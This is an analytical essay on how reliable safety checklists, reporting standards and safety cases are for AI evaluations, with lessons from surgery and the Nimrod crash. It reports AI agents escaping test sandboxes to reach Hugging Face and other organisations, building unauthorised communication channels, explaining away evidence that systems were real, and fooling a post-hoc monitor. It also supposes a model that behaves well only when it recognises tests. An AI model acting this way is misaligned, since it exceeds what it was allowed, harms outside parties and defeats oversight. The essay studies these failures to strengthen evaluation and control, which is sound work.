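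One operating room is a small sample, but direct observation elsewhere gave similar results. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) reports on 854 operations watched by trained observers at ten hospitals that had described using the checklist as standard practice. Compliance fell short and varied between surgical specialties. *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist* (Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues, 2018) describes "snapshot audits", similar to unannounced inspections, at a university hospital in Graz, Austria. Independent observers followed all three stages of the checklist, and the hospital acted on what they saw, with a report on possible improvements after each day of observation.

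### AI tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several developers' agents reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Most of these tests were supposed to be contained.

The most serious known case involved OpenAI. In July, agents in an internal evaluation escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had assumed that the sandbox would keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents exploited previously unknown flaws. OpenAI could therefore have truthfully answered yes if a checklist had asked whether anyone had validated the isolation.

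OpenAI could have had more protections behind the sandbox. It did not apply the safeguards it uses for customers, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It also did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations, although it used them on many training runs.

One warning came in late May, when an internal team noticed disallowed internet access. In early July, OpenAI opened a security incident, made repairs and resumed the evaluations. The leaders responsible for that response did not know that agents had set up an unauthorised way to communicate. A restart checklist might not have helped, since the people filling it in would have lacked this crucial fact.

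OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in six runs, all in environments built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic had assumed that these environments had no internet access and told the models so in its prompts. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environments were connected to the internet, and neither company noticed until the review.

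Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had not adequately checked the isolation before the runs. It acknowledged that carefully validating every route to the internet and monitoring the runs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In a later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it conceded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

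Other developers had similar problems. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each said their models had reached the public internet during tests by the evaluator Irregular and blamed a misconfigured environment. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular attributed most of the issues to its own controls on internet access and promised new protocols.

eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes a different kind of case, which the British government's AI institute reported in August. Researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. The institute found no resulting harm. Checking whether internet access was off would not have helped, because the researchers had deliberately allowed it.

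### Checks added afterwards

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under a set of practices that amounts to a conduct checklist. It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them, and says it follows them too:

- Verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is isolated, with no internet access by default.
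- Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the task can be solved, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it.
- State in the prompt which targets and actions are allowed, as instructions and not as claims about the environment.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

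OpenAI introduced stronger isolation and now tests it continuously. It requires chain-of-thought monitoring for any evaluation or reinforcement learning in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It also wrote clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

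Some of the checks address what went wrong in the incidents. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so verifying the isolation before each run could have prevented them. OpenAI's data give some support to the item on solvable tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed through their unauthorised channel. However, a task that no model has solved may still be solvable, so testers need a known solution or an expert's judgement to complete this item.

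Evidence for the monitors comes from replaying the incidents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitor during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found that Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But a separate monitor that reviewed runs afterwards would have missed the most worrying case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A tester relying on that monitor could have truthfully ticked the box for monitoring and still missed the case.

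### Why the incidents are not a test of checklists

Developers designed the new checks after studying these incidents, so it's unsurprising that the checks seem to fit them. A fair test would need later incidents and comparable evaluations done without the checks.

There is no such comparison group. METR (2026) says that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is hard to use as a comparison because METR may have tested different models on different tasks, and it doesn't say in the statement which checks it used. An initial scan can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first review overlooked a set of runs that contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

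Anthropic's experience also shows why counting incidents over time would mislead. Better monitoring finds more incidents, so a company that adopts a checklist and monitors more closely may seem to become less safe. A fall in incidents after August might not be due to checklists, because developers also paused tests, rebuilt sandboxes and changed how they train models in the same few months.

These incidents also provide little evidence about reporting checklists, because the failures lay mainly in how developers and their partners set up and supervised the tests, not in claims they had published. STREAM's criteria would not have revealed an open internet connection. More accurate reporting of the results would not have helped much either, because Anthropic says it saw no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its pre-release tests. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs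 of simulation with signs of reality and lacked a solution within the permitted scope.

Anthropic's account of what went wrong did include overclaiming. In July, it described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, and said the models had believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew this as too strong because it had relied on what the models said they believed. Its later experiments suggested that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that the environment was real, its behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous.

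The correction affects what belongs on a checklist. If a model tends to explain away warnings, testers need an accurate prompt and also isolation and monitoring that don't depend on the model's judgement. An accurate prompt alone might have been enough if false information in the prompt had been the only problem.

### What incident data would allow a test

A useful incident record would cover the test conditions as well as the harm. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning developed. It also wants them to trace the root causes and ask whether the planned remedies would address them.

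To evaluate a checklist, researchers would also need to know which checks testers completed before each run, who verified them, and what the answers were, including for runs in which nothing went wrong. Otherwise, they might find that testers had skipped a check before most incidents without knowing whether testers skip it just as often before uneventful runs.

Current disclosures fall well short of this. The Record notes that Irregular did not say how many incidents occurred in total. For the Hugging Face case, two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its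 agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. The first warnings came in May, so their investigation was poorly suited to establishing whether an earlier check could have stopped the agents.

Anthropic has agreed to a broader investigation of its four incidents, in which METR can interview employees and see transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred. METR's wider arrangement with the company also covers incidents, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

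Even complete records would contain few serious incidents. Anthropic's July review found three in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. If a checklist halved that rate, researchers would need about 2.2 million runs with it and 2.2 million without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The real number would be higher because runs in the same environment share faults. Four of the six runs involved in the three incidents affected the same organisation.

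Near misses are much more common than incidents. When Anthropic scanned its internal evaluations, it found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of without compromising anything outside them. Developers could report such cases to a shared database, along with the number of environments they checked.

Researchers can also create near misses on purpose. In November 2026, Anthropic published a test called Siren, in which it gave six models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misused resources outside the permitted environment in 25.8% of scenarios, compared with 0.6% to 1.6% for the newest models. Stating the environment's rules explicitly reduced attempts to go beyond it. This is direct evidence for one item on Anthropic's list, although the test measured attempts in an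 artificial setting, not real incidents. A study would need about 150 scenarios in each group to detect a halving of the 25.8% rate, and far more to detect a halving of the newest models' rates.

A similar experiment could test whether a checklist helps people find faults before a run. Researchers could plant harmless faults, such as a connection that leads only to a second sealed sandbox, in copies of test environments and randomly assign teams to inspect the copies with or without the checklist. If teams found 50% of the faults without it and 70% with it, about 93 independent faults in each group would be enough to detect the improvement. The experiment would cover only faults the researchers had thought to plant, so it could not show whether a checklist protects against unknown flaws like those in OpenAI's sandbox.

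## How a completed checklist can be mistaken for a valid evaluation

Readers who take a completed checklist as proof that the tests behind a safety claim were sound can end up worse informed than if they had seen no checklist, even if every answer on it is true.

### Good reporting of a weak test

McCaslin and colleagues warn readers not to use their STREAM standard directly to judge whether a model is safe, because it covers only how well a developer describes its tests.

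Suppose one developer tests its model with a single plain prompt, no tools and one attempt per question. It publishes the prompt, explains how it wrote it, and lists the time limit and other settings. Another has six researchers work on elicitation for eight weeks, as in one of STREAM's invented examples, but reports only that it "used extensive elicitation". Under STREAM, the first developer would probably get full marks for describing its elicitation and the second would get none. A reader who took these marks as a measure of test quality would trust the weaker test more.

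Disclosure helps people who read the report. Readers of the first report can see how little the developer tried and discount a low score accordingly, while readers of the second have to guess. But disclosure doesn't help people who see only the grade, and grades can easily circulate without the report, since McCaslin and colleagues suggest displaying them as a chart.

### A score of 91%

Suppose a report fully meets 21 of STREAM's 23 applicable criteria, scoring 91%, but misses the two that cover elicitation details and the falsification condition. Despite the high score, readers can't tell whether a low test result reflects the model or the prompts, or what result would have changed the developer's mind.

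A report that misses any two of the 23 criteria scores 91%. A report that left out only the agreement between graders and the time staff had to consider the results would get that score, but its conclusion would be much easier to check than that of a report that left out more important information.

Adding up the grades for several tests makes a gap even harder to see. Of the 23 criteria, 18 apply to each test separately and five can apply once to the whole report. A report on ten tests has 10 × 18 + 5 = 185 items, so leaving out the falsification condition would lower its total by about half a percentage point.

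The 91% report is hypothetical, since even the best-reported test in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* scored far lower. But its missing items are realistic, because none of the reports in that comparison supplied them in full. Developers will probably add the easy items first, as PLOS ONE authors did with animals' living conditions. If so, scores could rise for years before developers fill the most important gaps.

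STREAM's requirement of full marks guards against this mistake, and total scores are reasonable for tracking whether reporting is improving. But someone else might choose a pass mark, such as 80%, and wrongly treat every report above it as adequate.

### Writing to satisfy the items

Once developers know how reviewers will grade their reports, they can write to satisfy the checklist items. This is often harmless, since readers can use a confidence interval even if the developer added it only to earn a point.

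One of McCaslin and colleagues' four goals was to prevent superficial compliance. They removed items of unclear value to outside reviewers and replaced vague questions with specific ones, which are hard to satisfy with filler. For instance, a vague item might cover "how the test was developed", while a specific one covers what experience the question writers have in the field or whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key.

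Items about reasoning are easier to satisfy with an uninformative answer. STREAM comes with an optional fill-in-the-blank template that includes a blank for the results that would have justified a higher risk level. A developer that ran only multiple-choice tests could write "if novices had produced a pathogen with the model's help". The developer would earn credit for the item because this describes evidence that would change the conclusion, even though none of its tests could have produced that evidence.

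A falsification condition that no test could have met is still better than none, because critics can quote it and point out the flaw. But a reviewer who only checks whether the report contains a falsification condition will miss that flaw.

### Flaws that no item catches

Checklist writers start from the flaws they know about. Reviewers can miss a known flaw even when the checklist has a good question about it, as when three developers screened each SWE-bench problem and still approved dozens of unfair ones. Testers may have no way to detect other flaws.

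A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A checklist can include an item on whether the testers looked for this, as *Evaluation Cards* does. But the testers could truthfully report that they looked and found nothing both if the model could not recognise tests and if it could do so without leaving any trace in its output.

Suppose a model would take a forbidden action in 10% of real tasks, but it recognises 90% of tests and never takes the action in those. Testers would see the forbidden action in only 1% of runs. With 10,000 independent runs, they could report a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 1.2% and fully satisfy a checklist's requirement to report uncertainty, although the rate in real use is ten times as high.

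This problem affects every kind of evaluation, so it is not an argument against checklists in particular. A checklist item about it is still useful because it may prompt testers to look for signs they would otherwise miss. But a developer should also state that its conclusion assumes the model behaves the same in tests as in real use, and should look for evidence of this outside the tests, for example by monitoring the model after release.

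### Spot checks on long reports

A reviewer who has time to check only a few claims may miss the false ones. If a report contains n claims, f of them are false, and the reviewer checks b claims at random, the probability that every checked claim is true is

C(n − f, b) / C(n, b),

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. With two false claims and five checks, the reviewer finds nothing wrong 22% of the time in a report with ten claims, but 88% of the time in a report with 80.

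*More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) gives a formula for how much to trust a document that has passed a partial check. If a proportion p of documents are reliable and the rest pass with probability q, the chance that a passing document is reliable is p / (p + (1 − p)q). The following table applies the paper's formulas to reports of different lengths, assuming that half of the reports contain no false claims and half contain two.

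| Claims in the report | Chance that five checks miss both false claims | Chance that a report is reliable after passing five checks | Checks needed to raise that chance to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 20 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 |
| 300 | 97% | 51% | 150 |

For the longest reports, passing the check hardly changes the initial 50% chance. The last row may be close to a real system card. The cards that Campsie and colleagues collected averaged about 30,700 words, so an average card would contain roughly 300 checkable claims if it made one per hundred words.

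Bańka and Chudziak wrote about AI-generated summaries and descriptions in digital libraries, not safety reports. They built artificial documents from claims that fact-checking datasets had labelled as supported or unsupported, then simulated 20 random checks of each document. When each check covered five claims and each unreliable document contained two unsupported claims, the overall pass rate rose from 61% to 94% as the documents grew from ten claims to 80. Someone who looked only at the pass rate might have concluded that the longer documents were better.

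These simulations add little to the formula beyond one useful comparison, because the researchers constructed the documents to fit its assumptions. When a fifth of the claims in every unreliable document were unsupported, the chance that a document that passed was reliable fell only from 82% to 76% as documents got longer. Spot checks are therefore least informative for long documents with few errors, such as a careful safety report that still overclaims.

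How many checks are enough depends on the value (V) of accepting a reliable document and the loss (L) from accepting an unreliable one. Bańka and Chudziak show that a reader should accept a document only if the chance that it is reliable is at least L / (V + L). If the loss is nine times the value, the reader needs a 90% chance. On the table's assumptions, that takes seven checks for a report with ten claims and 53 for one with 80.

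The formula also assumes that the reviewer never misjudges a claim. If the reviewer recognises a false claim only 70% of the time, a ten-claim report with two false claims passes five checks 41% of the time instead of 22%.

Good reviewers start with the claims that matter most to the conclusion rather than choosing at random. Suppose a report makes 300 claims and two are false. Ten random checks would miss both false claims 93% of the time. If a reviewer could first narrow the 300 claims to 20 that included both false ones, ten random checks of those 20 would miss both only 24% of the time. But this requires a reviewer who understands the argument and a report in which the argument is easy to find. More disclosure can make the argument harder to find, because a developer that meets more of STREAM's criteria will usually write a longer report.

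### The Nimrod safety case

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries have long used safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case requires much more reasoning than a checklist, but people can likewise assume it is sound because it is finished.

In September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The aircraft had a safety case that took almost four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

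BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work, and a Ministry of Defence team did the third. According to the review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified" but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. One of these hazards was the risk of fire from a hot pipe near the fuel system, the most likely cause of the crash. The ministry's team later rated it "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved BAE's work without reading any of its reports.

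Despite the length of the Nimrod safety case, someone who looked up five of its hazards at random would have had about a 92% chance of finding at least one still open, because 40% of them were (1 − 0.6⁵). But many of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

Haddon-Cave (2017) found similar problems in other military safety cases and lists twelve shortcomings in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. Many were too long and gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, much as a checklist total gives every item the same weight. Their writers mainly wanted to comply with the rules, and auditors examined the process instead of the substance. He also cites a former railway inspector, who told an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that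 auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when used properly. He recommended keeping them but making them shorter and involving the crews who flew and maintained the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that their writers would not start by assuming the aircraft was safe. According to *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA), the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name. The MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, has a chapter on common pitfalls, including those of the Nimrod case. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, gives its inspectors a similar list of pitfalls.

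Regulators evidently think safety cases are worth keeping, but that is weak evidence that they work. *Safety Cases*, a paper by safety researchers, treats their effectiveness as an open question and discusses how to study it. An accident inquiry can't settle the question because it examines a safety case that failed, not the accidents that other safety cases may have prevented. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. He was judging in hindsight, but his conclusion is fairly credible because the fatal hazard was already on BAE's list.

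### Safety cases for AI

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies, and the British government's AI institute made them a research priority in 2024. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that this work leaves out much of what makes safety cases useful in other industries. Engineers in those industries develop the safety argument from design until the system is retired. AI researchers have mostly written arguments for release, when a developer explains why its tests found no unacceptable danger.

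Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aviation, where engineers consider an aircraft safe because of careful decisions throughout its development, including but not limited to testing. A developer that starts its safety case after building the model can no longer use it to choose safer training data or methods. They warn that a safety case written this late may become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

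One published template for cybersecurity places evidence directly under the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", without an argument to connect the two. OpenAI's report on o3 similarly lacked an argument connecting its biology scores to its conclusion. A diagram with boxes for claims and evidence can make such a gap harder to notice, because it looks like a complete argument.

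Some of the disagreement is about scope. Clymer and colleagues, who wrote one of the most influential papers on AI safety cases, deliberately focused on deployment decisions and noted that others could adapt their framework to training decisions. A safety case for a single release can be useful, as long as readers don't take it as a judgement of the whole development process. Feakins and colleagues also concede that the researchers they criticise use rigorous tests and are not trying to produce documents that merely confirm a conclusion.

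Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer can stop testing once it has one convincing safety case. Feakins and colleagues call this a misreading, because the Ministry of Defence expects reviews to continue until a system goes out of service.

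This reply describes how people should use safety cases, which doesn't address Bowen and colleagues' objection about what a developer can get away with. The Nimrod case supports the objection because the ministry's own team approved a seriously incomplete document. A company under pressure to release a model has at least as much reason as that team to stop investigating once it has a persuasive argument.

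The example that Feakins and colleagues offer as an improvement covers development, deployment and monitoring after release, but its top-level claim is that the AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Two safety experts at the University of York advise arguing that "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe", and Haddon-Cave endorses their advice. Anyone who sets out to show that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is.

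### Testing the remedies

A checklist could make a few items compulsory, so that a report without them fails whatever its total. Good candidates are the details of elicitation, the rule-out and falsification conditions, and the argument connecting the scores to the conclusion. The 91% report would then fail. Giving these items more weight instead would be less reliable, because the report would still score 68% (21 ÷ 31) even if elicitation details and the falsification condition each counted five times as much as any other item.

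A short compulsory list is easier to enforce than STREAM's requirement of full marks, because more developers can comply. A developer with an independent 90% chance of meeting each item on a four-item list has a 66% chance of meeting them all. But developers will put most of their effort into satisfying the short list. Reviewers therefore need the authority to reject an empty answer, such as a falsification condition that none of the developer's tests could have met.

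An outside reviewer could expose empty answers, but only if it checks the claims. QinetiQ's approval of the Nimrod safety case gave readers confidence but no information. A reviewer should state which claims it checked, how it chose them and what it found. Readers could then tell whether "independently reviewed" meant that the reviewer had checked five claims out of 300 or all the claims that supported the conclusion.

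McCaslin and colleagues suggest that outside evaluators hired by a developer fill in the parts of the checklist they know best, such as how they constructed a test. This is efficient and probably makes the answers more accurate. But the evaluators would be describing their own work, so someone else still needs to check that work and judge whether all the parts together support the conclusion.

Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces and their regulator, rather than the manufacturer, to write safety cases. The armed forces operated the Nimrod, and their crews had the strongest personal interest in its safety. This recommendation is hard to apply to AI because a developer usually both builds and operates its model, while much of the risk falls on the public. A closer equivalent might be for a government AI institute to write the assessment, though it would need much more staff and access than most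 outside evaluators have now.

A developer or regulator could also pay reviewers to find faults. In his speech, Haddon-Cave cites a warning from Tim Kelly, one of the York experts, that safety cases need, but often lack, people with the skills to challenge their assumptions. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case.

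After the Nimrod crash, the government rejected a recommendation to rename safety cases. Feakins and colleagues treat this as the Ministry of Defence rejecting risk cases, and they also object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. But rejecting a new name is little evidence of whether a second document that argues the opposite side would help.

Paying reviewers for the faults they find would encourage them to look for the weakest claims instead of sampling at random. It could also encourage them to report trivial errors, so payment should depend on whether a fault would change the conclusion. Someone other than the developer would have to judge this. Even with these payments, reviewers wouldn't reliably detect a model that recognises tests, because they can't report a fault that leaves no trace.

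Narrower claims would help with that problem. Instead of writing that a model is safe to release, a developer could write that it found no dangerous abilities in specified tests using specified methods, and that it assumes the model will behave the same way in use. The developer could also list the claims its conclusion depends on, and if there were ten, a reviewer could check them all.

A developer can narrow its claims so far that they no longer help anyone decide whether to release the model. To address this, Feakins and colleagues recommend that AI developers adopt an approach from British safety law. Engineers reduce each risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They document the remaining risk, and a named person or organisation decides whether to accept it. An AI developer following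 this approach could admit that its tests did not rule out a dangerous ability, explain which safeguards it had added, and name the executive who had accepted the remaining risk.
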